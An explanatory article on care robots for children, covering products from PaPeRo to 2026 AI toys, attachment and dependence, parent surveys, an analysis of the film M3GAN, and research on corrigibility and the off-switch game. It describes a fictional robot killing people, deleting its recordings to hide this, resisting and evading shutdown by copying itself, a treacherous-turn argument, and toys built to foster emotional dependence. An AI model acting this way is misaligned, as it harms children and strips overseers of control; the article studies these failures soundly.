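# Care Robots for Children: Attachment, Obsession and Harm

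## Machines that look after children, and the risks at issue

A care robot is a machine with a body that stands in for a person some of the time by supervising, soothing, entertaining or physically tending a child. Care robots range from talking plush animals to household robots with arms. No product on sale in 2026 replaces a human carer, but families can buy or rent machines that do parts of the work. One keeps a four-year-old talking while a parent cooks, another sends pictures of the playroom to a phone, and a few can pick toys up off the floor.

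Machines that look after children can injure a child or leak a family's data, as other appliances can. Their care also carries two risks of its own. A machine may keep doing what its maker or owner set it to do long after this has stopped helping the child, and a child may come to depend on a machine in ways that crowd out people. Novelists and film-makers explored both risks well before engineers could build such machines. Their stories help in thinking about the risks, but evidence about real machines has to come from observing children, testing products and monitoring those products after sale. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered bans on AI companion toys.

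### What the machines can do

It helps to sort care robots by ability, because each ability brings its own way of going wrong.

Some of these machines only talk, such as the internet-connected toys with voice chatbots described in *AI Toys*, a product review by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that composes a new reply to whatever the child says. Older talking dolls could only play recorded phrases. An AI companion toy is one that holds open-ended conversations in this way and that its maker presents as a friend. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reported that such toys may tell children they "love" them, bring up past conversations and ask about the child's daily life.

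Robots can monitor children with cameras or tracking devices, and PaPeRo, a small mobile robot that the Japanese electronics company NEC developed in the 2000s, used both. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, describe how cameras in its "eyes" sent images to a parent's computer or mobile phone, while an ultrasonic sensor carried by each child let the robot locate several children at once and tell them apart. This monitoring allows a parent to leave the room, but it also means that someone may be watching when a child believes she is alone with a friend.

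A robot on wheels or legs can follow a child, unlike a toy that cannot move. In April 2026, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV investigated a toy of each kind in *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*: the Alilo Smart Bunny, a talking rabbit, and the Miko Mini, a robot with wheels, a screen and a camera. "It's looking at me right now," a mother said of the Miko.

PaPeRo had nine touch sensors on its head and body, enough to detect a pat or a blow, but it had no arms to respond with. A robot with arms can act on the child and the child's things, which includes taking a toy out of the child's hand as well as putting toys away.

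### From PaPeRo to the home robots of 2026

Kyodo News' *Nagoya robot developer to release 'Hello Kitty' robot* (2004) reported the Tokyo unveiling of the Hello Kitty robot, one of the early childcare machines. It stood 52 centimetres tall and weighed 6 kilograms. It could recognise up to ten faces but could not walk, and it would cost just over 400,000 yen, then about 4,000 dollars. According to Engadget's *Hello Kitty robot* (2004), it moved its head and arms and drew on some 20,000 programmed conversations. Despite its modest abilities, a marketing website that Sharkey and Sharkey quote recommended it to people without much time to stay with their child.

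In March 2005, NEC announced a childcare model of its PaPeRo robot in *NEC Realizes Enhanced Version of its PaPeRo Robots* (2005). It had speech recognition meant to work in noisy nurseries, and a jacket with a wireless microphone so that the robot could tell which of several children was speaking. NEC engineers Fujita, Ohnaka and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Development of Personal Robot PaPeRo and its Experiment at EXIPO 2005 AICHI* that they had designed it to play with children and watch over them at nursery, school and home. A year later, NEC and the telephone company NTT DoCoMo presented a version that Reuters called a babysitter in its headline, *A Japanese company unveils a babysitter robot* (2006). An NEC manager said at the launch that falling birthrates and ageing populations were raising demand for "watching over and protecting small children and elderly adults". NEC later shifted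 its emphasis towards elderly people, and IEEE Spectrum described PaPeRo robots reminding nursing-home residents to take their medication.

All these machines were poor at conversation. PaPeRo could answer a few simple questions and run a quiz, and when it couldn't follow what was said, it made a joke or danced. Sharkey and Sharkey expected robots to hold superficially convincing conversations with young children within five to ten years. Language models eventually made this possible, first in companion robots such as Moxie, whose maker announced at the end of 2024 that it was closing, and then in many cheaper toys.

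The market is most crowded in China. Huxiu's business-news article *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (roughly, "AI is raising your child for you", 2026) puts the Chinese market for AI toys at 29 billion yuan in 2025, growing by more than 50% a year, with over 30 new products that year. According to the article, companies market the toys to parents as screen-free education, offering English practice, riddles and popular science, but the design and launch events centre on an "AI friend" that understands feelings. Many parents, it reports, think they are buying a superior reading aid when they are actually buying a companion.

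Robots with arms have reached far fewer homes. *机器人进家* ("Robots enter the home"; Hu, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes several exhibitors' mock living rooms at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. One robot fetched an apple on request. Another company's robot, told to tidy up, put a cola in the refrigerator and a bowl in the dishwasher. Staff from both companies told Hu that these were demonstrations and that they had no plans yet to enter homes. A third company rented out its robot for 3,000 yuan a month, and its co-founder claimed more than 500 paying households. The robot could put away toys and clothes, but he said its main uses were keeping children company and checking on old people who live alone.

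Hu concluded that makers are starting with education and companionship because housework is still too hard. The robots on show were slow, and in a noisy hall they did not always respond promptly to spoken commands. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) explains that homes are harder for robots than factories, which have fixed routes and steady light. In a home, chairs move, toys turn up on the floor and the same cup may be in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next. Companies are therefore selling robots as companions for children before the robots can reliably do chores such as clearing the table. One example is the Qiyuan Q1, a robot small enough to fit in a backpack, which its maker designed for companionship and entertainment and had not yet delivered as of mid-September 2026.

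### Attachment, and fondness for a bear

In developmental psychology, attachment means a child's lasting tie to a particular carer, a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby built the theory, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth tested it by observing infants with their mothers. Psychologists look for four signs of attachment. The child tries to stay close to the carer in preference to others. When hurt or frightened, she goes to the carer for comfort, which makes the carer a "safe haven". When nothing is wrong, she treats the carer as a "secure base", exploring and checking back now and then. She also protests when the carer leaves.

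The quality of an infant's attachment depends on how the carer behaves. In Sharkey and Sharkey's summary of her work, Ainsworth gave most weight to sensitivity, which means noticing an infant's cues, understanding them, and responding promptly and appropriately. For example, a sensitive carer gives a hungry baby food rather than a rattle.

A bond is any lasting affection for a person, animal or thing, whether or not it meets the tests for attachment. A three-year-old can have a bond with her teddy bear without being attached to it. She may be unable to sleep without the bear and distraught when it goes missing, which looks much like the protest at separation described above. But when she wakes one night with an earache, she holds the bear and calls for her father, who can find out what hurts, fetch medicine and decide whether to ring a doctor. Her tie to her father is an attachment because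 she turns to him, and not to the bear, for help.

A talking robot falls somewhere between the two. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early brain development, points out in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that a child playing with a bear supplies both halves of the conversation. Sharkey and Sharkey add that the child stays in control of the game, whereas a robot keeps acting when nobody is holding it or even standing nearby. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Klein that talking, moving toys may "seem more alive" than a teddy bear to children who are already prone to magical thinking. The robot therefore acts on its own initiative, as a carer does, but lacks a carer's understanding of what is wrong. Researchers would have to observe children with these robots to learn whether the tie ever shows all four signs, since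 makers' claims about friendship do not establish this.

Misaligned attachment is a child's tie to a machine that the machine's behaviour strengthens at the expense of the child's interests. "Attachment" has a looser meaning here than in psychology, since the tie need not meet psychologists' criteria. NewsNation reported that testers found toys that "act dismayed when you say you have to leave". A child might stay to console such a toy and miss an afternoon with a friend. Her father may also look sad when he drops her at nursery, but he wants her to go in. Common Sense Media (2026) goes further, claiming that companies deliberately use design features to create emotional attachment. Testing a toy cannot by itself establish what its designers intended, though marketing these products as friends makes the claim easier to believe.

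### Obsession in the machine and in the child

People speak of obsession in both parties, and the word means something different for each.

A machine is obsessed when it pursues one objective, the quantity or instruction that its choices serve, and gives no weight to anything else. Calling it obsessed does not imply that it has feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a robot that takes doughnuts away from a child to stop her becoming obese. The robot need not be faulty, and most parents would share its aim up to a point. But an obsessed robot would take the doughnuts even if it were her birthday, she had eaten only one that month, or her mother had bought the box.

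The corresponding problem in the child is dependence, meaning use of a machine that the child cannot easily stop or that takes the place of people the child needs. A two-year-old in the WSB-TV investigation kept asking for the talking rabbit to be turned back on, but this was simple enthusiasm, which two-year-olds show for most things. A customer review of the Hello Kitty robot, which Sharkey and Sharkey preserved, describes something closer to dependence. The parent was delighted that their son now hardly spoke to them, and reported that "he no longer asks to go to the park or the zoo". Sharkey and Sharkey could not authenticate the review, and it may well be a joke. It still shows why dependence is easy to miss, since a child who has stopped asking for people looks happily occupied to a parent in the next room.

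Either kind of obsession can occur alone. The doughnut robot would be more likely to put a child off than to make her attached to it, and a child can become dependent on a machine that has no objective concerning her. The two occur together when the machine's objective is to get the child to use it. If a company tunes a toy to lengthen conversations and gives no weight to sleep or friends, the toy meets its objective by making the child dependent on it. Some robot makers present their products as a remedy for children's dependence on other devices. Tian Hua, whose company owns the Qiyuan brand, told Hu that many parents worry about children hooked on phones, and that personal robots could offer a new way of interacting along with education and company. That would help only if children found it easier to stop using the robot than the phone.

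### Who sets the boundaries

A boundary is a limit that the machine should respect. A child can set one: if a boy building a tower tells the robot to go away, it should stop talking and withdraw. Parents can also set boundaries, such as lights out at eight and no conversation with the robot after that. Other people's rights set limits too. A classmate who comes to play has not agreed to have a camera follow him around the house, even if the host family has accepted it.

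Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 8,563 Chinese schoolchildren by the China Youth and Children Research Center, in which more than 60% had used AI but only 32.1% of families had set rules for it. Primary-school pupils were the most likely to chat with AI or confide in it.

A child's privacy and wishes can also conflict with her parents' right to know and with her own safety. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a child telling a robot friend, in confidence, about abuse by her parents, who would ordinarily be entitled to know what a very young child says. They also imagine a child about to run into heavy traffic, where a robot that could stop her surely should, even if she has told it to leave her alone. They see a difficulty in trusting the robot's sensors and classifications to recognise real danger. This is one reason parents need the last word in practice as well as in principle. Researchers use the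 term corrigibility for a machine's readiness to let the responsible people correct it or switch it off.

### What the public and parents think

*Public Attitudes towards Robots* (TNS Opinion & Social, 2012), a survey for the European Commission, was based on 26,751 face-to-face interviews in the then 27 EU member states in February and March 2012. *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?* (Prescott, 2013) highlighted that 60% of respondents agreed that robots should be banned from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, while only 7% wanted to ban their military use. In the survey, 34% wanted to ban robots from education. Because the question about care grouped children with elderly and disabled people, the result doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of childcare. Robohub's summary of the survey also reported that people would feel very uncomfortable with a robot looking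 after their children, and were uneasy even about one walking the dog. Prescott observed that people were rejecting robot carers that did not yet exist in any real way.

For *AI in the Toy Box*, Robb and Mann (2026) surveyed 1,004 American parents of children aged eight or under in December 2025. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* gives the margin of error as 3.4 percentage points. Of the parents surveyed, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one, though only 15% had already bought one, according to Klein's breakdown. Another 43% did not intend to buy one, and 83% of all parents surveyed were worried about the collection of personal information.

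Makers sell AI toys mainly as companions, but 56% of parents surveyed did not want one as a companion for their child, while 19% would at least somewhat like it. Among parents whose children played with AI toys every day, 48% expressed some interest in a companion, compared with 12% of those whose children did not use them. Living with the toys may make parents less opposed to the idea, or parents who never objected may be the ones who buy them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

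BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 parents in Britain, 50% of whom had bought their child an AI toy or learning device. BSI, the national standards body, counted tablets as well as interactive robots and included children up to 16, so this figure is a poor measure of how many children have companion toys. Parents were about as likely to let a child play unsupervised with an AI toy (54%) as in the street (51%). Yet 65% worried that AI toys could replace real friendships or emotional connections, and fewer than half thought their child could tell an AI from a human. 69% said they would be more likely to buy a toy with educational content, and 91% considered a recognised safety mark for AI toys important, though BSI sells certification and so has some interest in this last finding.

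## M3GAN, a robot told to protect one child from all harm

*M3GAN*, a 2022 horror comedy directed by Gerard Johnstone, is about a robot doll that kills people in the course of looking after a girl. For most of the film, the robot pursues only the objective its maker gave it, which makes it a clear example of obsession in a machine. Because the film is fiction, it can help explain how such an objective might go wrong, but not how likely that is.

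Gemma, a roboticist at a Seattle toy company, takes in her niece Cady after Cady's parents die in a car crash. Gemma has little time for a child and knows little about caring for one. She has been building M3GAN, a child-sized robot whose name stands for "Model 3 Generative Android". She finishes the prototype, pairs it with Cady, and instructs it to protect her from physical and emotional harm. Gemma later admits that she had no time to install parental controls, a detail Hyperreal Film Club mentions in its review.

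M3GAN is patient and attentive company, and Cady adores it. When a neighbour's dog attacks Cady, M3GAN kills the dog. When a boy called Brandon bullies her, M3GAN tears his ear and chases him until he falls onto a road, where a car kills him. After the dog's owner, Celia, harasses Gemma and Cady about her missing pet, M3GAN kills her too. Gemma becomes suspicious, finds that the robot's video records are missing or corrupt, and takes M3GAN to her laboratory. When two colleagues try to shut it down for good, it reactivates itself, nearly hangs one of them, kills Gemma's boss and his assistant, and drives back to the house. There it fights Gemma and then attacks Cady, who stops it by stabbing a chip in its head with a screwdriver.

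### From the instruction to the killings

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he saw the film, praised its first four-fifths in *Movie Review* for treating M3GAN as a machine that optimises an objective function. Such a machine uses a formula to score outcomes and chooses the action with the best score. Clark Seanor's review in the magazine Strange Horizons also describes M3GAN as a system that chooses whatever action is most likely to bring about a desired outcome. On this view, the first three deaths follow from Gemma's instruction.

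The dog has attacked Cady once and may do so again, and Gemma has tried and failed to get rid of it legally. Brandon hurts Cady. Celia, an angry neighbour, frightens and upsets Cady, so she counts as a threat too, because the instruction covers emotional harm. Killing Celia would remove the risk entirely, while a warning or a taller fence would leave some. Nothing in the instruction counts against killing, because it covers only harm to Cady. M3GAN also hides the dog's body and deletes recordings to protect Cady, since Gemma would take the robot away if she found out.

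M3GAN has a reason to resist shutdown even if it does not fear death, because it cannot protect Cady while it is off. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, gave the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its own off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Early in the film, M3GAN shuts down when Gemma tells it to. Later it tries to talk her out of shutting it down, and in the end it overrides the shutdown mechanism.

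Cady's dependence on the robot makes this worse. When Gemma takes M3GAN to the laboratory, Cady becomes so distraught that she slaps her aunt. M3GAN's instruction covers emotional harm, and removing the robot would now harm Cady, so the more she depends on M3GAN, the stronger its reason to stay switched on. Aaronson found this part of the story entirely plausible. Just before the crash, Cady's parents worry that she is addicted to her iPad. Gemma then lets her spend endless hours with M3GAN, partly because it makes Cady happy and partly so that she can get back to work herself. Gemma eventually tells Cady that the robot has been distracting her from her loss without helping her cope with it.

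Aaronson thinks the film abandons its own logic in the last fifth, when the robot resists shutdown and tries to kill almost everyone in sight. Resisting shutdown does fit the instruction to protect Cady, and so, at a stretch, does attacking the people who are about to dismantle the robot. But the attack on Cady does not fit, because she is the one person M3GAN was told to protect. Near the end M3GAN announces that it has a new primary user, itself, and nobody explains how the objective changed. Aaronson suspects that the writers were giving audiences the killing spree they expected.

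Yair Halberstadt, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that a neural network may not pursue the objective it was trained on. For example, a network trained to walk towards a target that is always on the right may learn only to walk right. M3GAN might therefore have learned something that resembled protecting Cady until conditions changed. Aaronson replied that he knew the distinction and had meant only that M3GAN appears to pursue Cady's protection until very near the end. A fault of this kind could explain the attack, although nothing in the film points to one.

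### What the objective leaves out

A small example with invented numbers shows how a protective robot can become violent when its objective leaves something out. Suppose a bully is tormenting Cady. The robot can warn her and call her aunt, keep her at home, or injure the bully. Each option is scored on the harm to Cady, the freedom and friends she loses, and the harm to other people.

| Option | Harm to Cady | Lost freedom and friends | Harm to others | Full cost |
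|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn Cady and call her aunt | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep Cady at home | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Injure the bully | 0 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

A robot that minimises harm to Cady considers only the first column of numbers, so it injures the bully. If Gemma adds a rule against hurting other people, the robot can no longer do that, but it still compares the other two options by harm to Cady alone, so it keeps her at home. Only a robot that counts all the downsides of each option gives the warning, even though this harms Cady the most. Most parents accept this kind of trade-off whenever they send a child to school.

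Even if the robot includes every column, it can choose badly when the weights are badly wrong. If it gave harm to others less than a tenth of its proper weight, the weighted harm of injuring the bully would fall below 4, and that option would again look best. If it gave Cady's freedom less than half its proper weight, the weighted harm of keeping her at home would fall below 4. The second mistake would be harder to notice, since a child who stays safely indoors gives neighbours and police no reason to call.

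### Would Asimov's laws have stopped it?

In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots obey three ranked laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

Aaronson called the killing in *M3GAN* "a trivially fixable alignment failure". Alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. M3GAN cares for Cady well and follows her wishes, which he took to show that the robot grasps the Second Law. He reasoned that it could therefore also understand the First Law and that the First Law takes priority. He added that he was not calling alignment easy in general. He also found it somewhat ludicrous that, in the plot, the disaster happens because Gemma had no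 time to install the safety modules. He compared this to concluding from *Jurassic Park* that a dinosaur park needs backup power for its fences.

In a much longer review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the laws would not help. He pointed out that M3GAN already has something like a ranked pair of laws, with protecting Cady first and obeying Gemma second. Unless Gemma's orders can override Cady's protection, the second law might as well not exist, because nearly everything Gemma does affects Cady's safety in some way, and the robot can refuse any order on that ground. In his view, putting "do not harm anyone" above or below "protect Cady" would not solve the problem either.

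The invented example lets us test both positions. Asimov's First Law covers the bully as well as Cady, so the robot has to add up harm to all the people involved. The total is 4 for the warning, 1 for keeping Cady at home and 20 for injuring the bully. The law saves the bully, as Aaronson expected, but the robot now confines Cady. If Gemma orders it to let her go to school, the robot must refuse, because the order comes under the Second Law and the risk to Cady comes under the First. The ranking that prevents the murder also takes away Gemma's authority over her own household, which supports Mowshowitz's objection. (Real robots that can restrain a child come up later, under home robots.)

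A defender of the laws could reply that the First Law already forbids confinement because confinement is a harm. Keeping Cady at home then has a harm score of 7, and the robot gives the warning. But the robot gets this right only by counting Cady's freedom and weighing it properly, and the order of the laws doesn't help. Gemma would still have to work out what counts as harm and how much, which she failed to do in the first place. The word "injure" also needs careful definition. M3GAN chases Brandon but never pushes him under the car. He falls and the driver cannot stop, so a narrowly written rule might not cover his death.

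A robot can also understand a rule without acting on it. M3GAN's cover-up suggests that it can already predict how people would react to a killing. It gives no weight to the deaths themselves, and a better understanding of the First Law would not change that. Another of Aaronson's readers, posting as David, argued that a machine clever enough to understand the laws is also clever enough to deceive people. Aaronson could fairly answer that his fix assumes designers build the rule in and the robot uses its understanding to apply it. This may well be easier than writing a precise definition of harm, but somebody would still have to check that the robot followed the rule when unsupervised.

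Mowshowitz is more worried about a partial fix. M3GAN plans poorly and gives its makers plenty of warning by talking back, refusing orders and killing repeatedly. He argues that a more capable machine with the same objective would behave well until it was too powerful to stop, a pattern safety researchers call a treacherous turn. If Gemma had found time for her safety modules, they might have removed the early warning signs without fixing the underlying fault, and the company might then have mass-produced the robot. Nobody has built such a machine, and M3GAN itself behaves in the opposite way. But part of the argument applies to simpler products, since a toy that behaves well in a showroom may behave differently after months with one child.

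Mowshowitz also blames what M3GAN picked up from Gemma. When M3GAN first asks about death, Gemma says everyone dies eventually and they should not make a big deal of it. She also threatens to deal with the neighbour's dog herself if its owner won't. A robot that learns its values from the people around it may take remarks like these as guidance, where a person would hear irritation. Seanor sees Gemma and her colleagues as competent people who failed to foresee the consequences of their work and carried on after the problems were apparent.

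### The cat in the kitchen

Russell's best-known example of a missing term involves children but no violence against people. A parent is late home from work, the children are hungry, and the fridge is empty. The domestic robot has learned that the children need food, but not that the cat's sentimental value to the family outweighs its nutritional value, so it cooks the cat. Russell joked that one headline about such an incident would finish the home-robot industry, which gives companies a strong reason to solve the problem early. The NZ Herald called the machine a "care robot" when it retold the story.

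Asimov's laws would not stop a robot from cooking the family cat. The First Law protects only human beings, and if a parent has told the robot to make dinner, the Second Law requires it to find something to cook. The family could add a rule about pets, but Russell doubts that adding rules can work in the long run. In a lecture described in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, he imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer and plans to give everyone tumours so that it has more chances to find a cure. People can forbid the mistakes they think of, but a machine more intelligent than they are will find others. He compared the problem to the story of King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

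Stuart Russell proposed that a robot should aim only at what people want, should begin uncertain about what that is, and should learn it mainly by observing their choices. It would place no value on its own survival, whereas Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect itself. If such a robot were considering cooking the family's cat for dinner, it would first phone the mother to ask whether that was acceptable.

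Russell admits that it is hard to decide whose wishes a robot should count, and by how much. He imagines a robot telling its hungry owner that people in South Sudan need help more urgently, so he must make his own dinner. A robot carer faces the same difficulty. The invented example gives harm to the bully full weight, but few parents would want a robot to leave their child alone because a stranger's child across town needed it more. A care robot should put the child in its charge first in some things and not in others, and neither a ranking of laws nor a total of everybody's interests captures that.

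### The off-switch game

A robot that asks before acting is partly corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) divides the shutdown part into three requirements. People must be able to turn the machine off safely, the machine must neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and it must otherwise keep doing its job well. M3GAN meets only the third. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 and showed how hard it is to write an objective with the properties they wanted.

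In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague studied when a robot would gain from leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure of U, the action's worth to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

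The robot's goal is to do well by the human. Let U be the action's value to the human. A well-informed human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The expected value of waiting, meaning the average weighted by probability, is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that relies on its own judgement must choose between acting and switching off before it knows U, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse on average, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

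Suppose M3GAN is thinking of keeping Cady home from school. It believes there is a 0.7 probability that this is worth +10 to Gemma and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20, because Cady would miss her friends. These numbers are again invented.

- If it acts at once, the expected worth is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it defers to Gemma, the expected worth is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The difference of 6 is the expected loss that Gemma's veto prevents. The veto is valuable because it depends on U. If Gemma pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and M3GAN would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about what the human wants.

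A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a human's approval. If M3GAN is sure that keeping Cady at home is worth +10, acting gives 10, and so does waiting for Gemma's approval if Gemma never makes a mistake. If Gemma wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting gives only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about the human's preferences does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational. M3GAN is in this position in the film because it has a fixed objective and doesn't question it. When Gemma reaches for the switch, M3GAN treats her as an obstacle rather than taking this as a sign that it has misunderstood what she wants.

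Uncertainty also makes the robot more tolerant of human error. Suppose Gemma is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one. At the odds above, waiting is still better than acting as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. If M3GAN were 98% sure that the action was good, waiting would be better only if Gemma were wrong less than about 4% of the time, and few parents are that reliable after a day's work.

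Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot gains σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C) by deferring, where π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if interruptions came at random. A confident robot with an erratic owner therefore has the weakest reason to defer.

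However, a robot that was unsure about everything would have to phone Gemma before pouring a glass of milk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes it less useful. They also found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a household robot has many.

### Who holds the switch

The result depends on assumptions that may not hold in a home with children. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the robot must already be trying to serve the human's interests, and that building such a robot is an unsolved problem. M3GAN's goal is instead to keep Cady from harm. Making M3GAN unsure what counts as harm would help only if it also treated Gemma's decisions as evidence of what does.

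The human's signal also has to be the robot's best source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this requirement among the conditions for deference. A robot that spends all day with a child would have plenty of other information, some of it unknown to her parents. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. The original game also lets the robot wait without penalty, but a robot watching a child run towards traffic has no time to consult anyone.

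Whether a robot should let someone switch it off also depends on that person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that giving so young a passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. After Russell's TED talk, the host Chris Anderson suggested a single built-in law that a robot must comply whenever anyone tries to switch it off. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a five-year-old in a self-driving car. A care robot must similarly distinguish between the people giving it orders. It should stop talking when Cady tells it to, but it should keep watching her beside a swimming pool even if she finds this annoying.

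A robot could use the reasoning behind this exception against a parent. Gemma is distracted, often puts her job ahead of Cady, and has misjudged M3GAN from the start. A robot that ignored people in proportion to their bad judgement would have good reason to ignore her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The proof does not show that uncertainty is enough, so an uncertain robot may still overrule a parent it considers hopeless.

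One response is to stop relying on the robot's doubts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes a small set of safety objectives that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* describes the scheme as lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Asimov's laws are also ranked, but the First Law is meant to cover every kind of harm, while Nayebi's scheme is meant to keep the machine open to correction. If M3GAN had ranked a working off switch above protecting Cady, Gemma could have stopped it after it killed the dog. She would still have had to notice what it was doing and be the right person to decide.

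### The sequel, and readings that could rescue any plot

In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the robot has survived by saving a copy of itself in Gemma's smart-home system. It offers to help her against AMELIA, a military robot built with M3GAN's technology, in return for a body. Gemma does not trust it and first confines it to a Moxie, a real-life companion robot. When she and her colleagues later build M3GAN a new body, they limit its ability to hurt people. In an essay on ethics and policy, also titled *M3GAN 2.0*, Williams, Kearns and Owens discuss these safeguards as an example of nonmaleficence, the duty to avoid doing harm.

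The sequel adds concern for harm to other people, which M3GAN's first instruction left out. M3GAN also expresses regret, and Cady urges it to help because helping is right, not because of its programming. At the climax M3GAN chooses to sacrifice itself, and Gemma triggers a device in its arm that destroys both robots. She then tells Congress that people should work alongside AI instead of trying to control it. Williams and colleagues see this as a story of humans and machines improving each other. The change of character is satisfying, but it doesn't show an engineer how to give a robot such values or check that it has them.

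The last scene also undoes the shutdown, because M3GAN has left a second copy of itself on Gemma's computer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* counts an off switch as working only if the machine ends up off when it waits for the human's decision and the human chooses "off". Gemma's device fails this test because it stops one body while the program survives elsewhere. M3GAN is now friendly but no more corrigible than in the first film.

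Mowshowitz also suggested an explanation for the first film's ending. M3GAN may have foreseen that Cady would reject it, and staged its final attack to break her bond with it and push her closer to Gemma. It might even have planned its own destruction for her sake. Mowshowitz offered this as a deliberately over-clever reading and doubted that the film-makers intended it. Aaronson, in an update to his review, worried that a viewer with enough effort and ingenuity could explain any plot this way, and compared the method to Talmudic exegesis. Another reader, Dan Staley, wondered whether a real AI could similarly persuade itself that any action served its goal.

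Aaronson's worry is justified, because the long-game reading rules nothing out. M3GAN's attack on Cady at the end fits the plan, but comforting her would have fitted it too. The simpler reading, that M3GAN minimises harm to Cady, implies that it should never attack her. The ending contradicts this, so a viewer can identify when the robot stops following its instruction.

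## Robot nannies in other fiction, from Asimov to Ishiguro

Writers were putting robots in charge of children eighty years before *M3GAN*, and few of their stories centre on murder. Works by Isaac Asimov, Philip K. Dick, Jack Williamson, Ted Chiang and Kazuo Ishiguro explore other ways such a machine can fail a child. Asimov's robot does nothing wrong, but a mother still wants it out of the house. The same questions apply to all five writers' work: what the machine is for, what the child comes to feel about it, who can set limits on it, and what goes wrong.

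### A safe robot and a mother who objects

"Robbie" first appeared in a magazine in 1940, and Asimov (1950) gave the story its familiar form in *I, Robot*. George and Grace Weston have spent half a year's income on a robot nursemaid for their eight-year-old daughter, Gloria. Robbie cannot speak, but it plays hide-and-seek, carries Gloria on its shoulders and listens to "Cinderella" over and over.

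After two years Grace wants to get rid of Robbie. She fears that some part will come loose and make the robot violent, and she is troubled that Gloria won't play with anyone else. George answers the first worry by saying that an engineer overhauls Robbie twice a year and that the First Law makes it impossible for a robot to harm a human being. He adds that Robbie was "constructed for only one purpose", to be a child's companion, and so cannot help being faithful and kind. Asimov put in the First Law when he revised the story, so in the 1940 version George had to rely on the single purpose. This is an odd reassurance, because a single purpose is also what makes M3GAN, a robot told to protect one child from all harm, so dangerous. Robbie is harmless because Asimov gave it a purpose that includes everything a parent would want.

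George has much less to say about the missing playmates. He tells Grace to pretend that Robbie is a dog, since he has seen hundreds of children who would rather have their dog than their father. Grace says that a dog is different but doesn't explain why. The game of hide-and-seek at the start of the story suggests one reason. Robbie runs far faster than Gloria, but it slows to a crawl just short of the tree to let her win. The village children would not let her win, and a girl who is used to winning may find them poor company. Robbie doesn't always indulge her, though. When Gloria accuses it of peeking, it refuses to give her a ride until she threatens to stop telling it stories.

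Robbie obeys Grace at once, even when she sends it out of the room, so the parents could have set any limits they liked, such as keeping certain afternoons for other children. Instead they do nothing for two years and then remove the robot while Gloria is out at a show. They tell her it walked away, and give her a collie. Grace expects the grief to pass in a few days, but Gloria stops smiling, loses five pounds in a month and cannot bear the sight of the dog. When her parents take her to New York to distract her, she assumes they are going to hire detectives to find Robbie.

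Gloria clearly shows two of the four signs of attachment, because she prefers Robbie's company to anyone else's and protests when the robot is gone. Asimov never shows her hurt or frightened with both Robbie and a parent within reach, so readers can't tell whom she would turn to for comfort. Whether or not psychologists would call her tie to Robbie attachment, she depends on the robot. Asimov isolates the risk of dependence by making Robbie safe in every other way.

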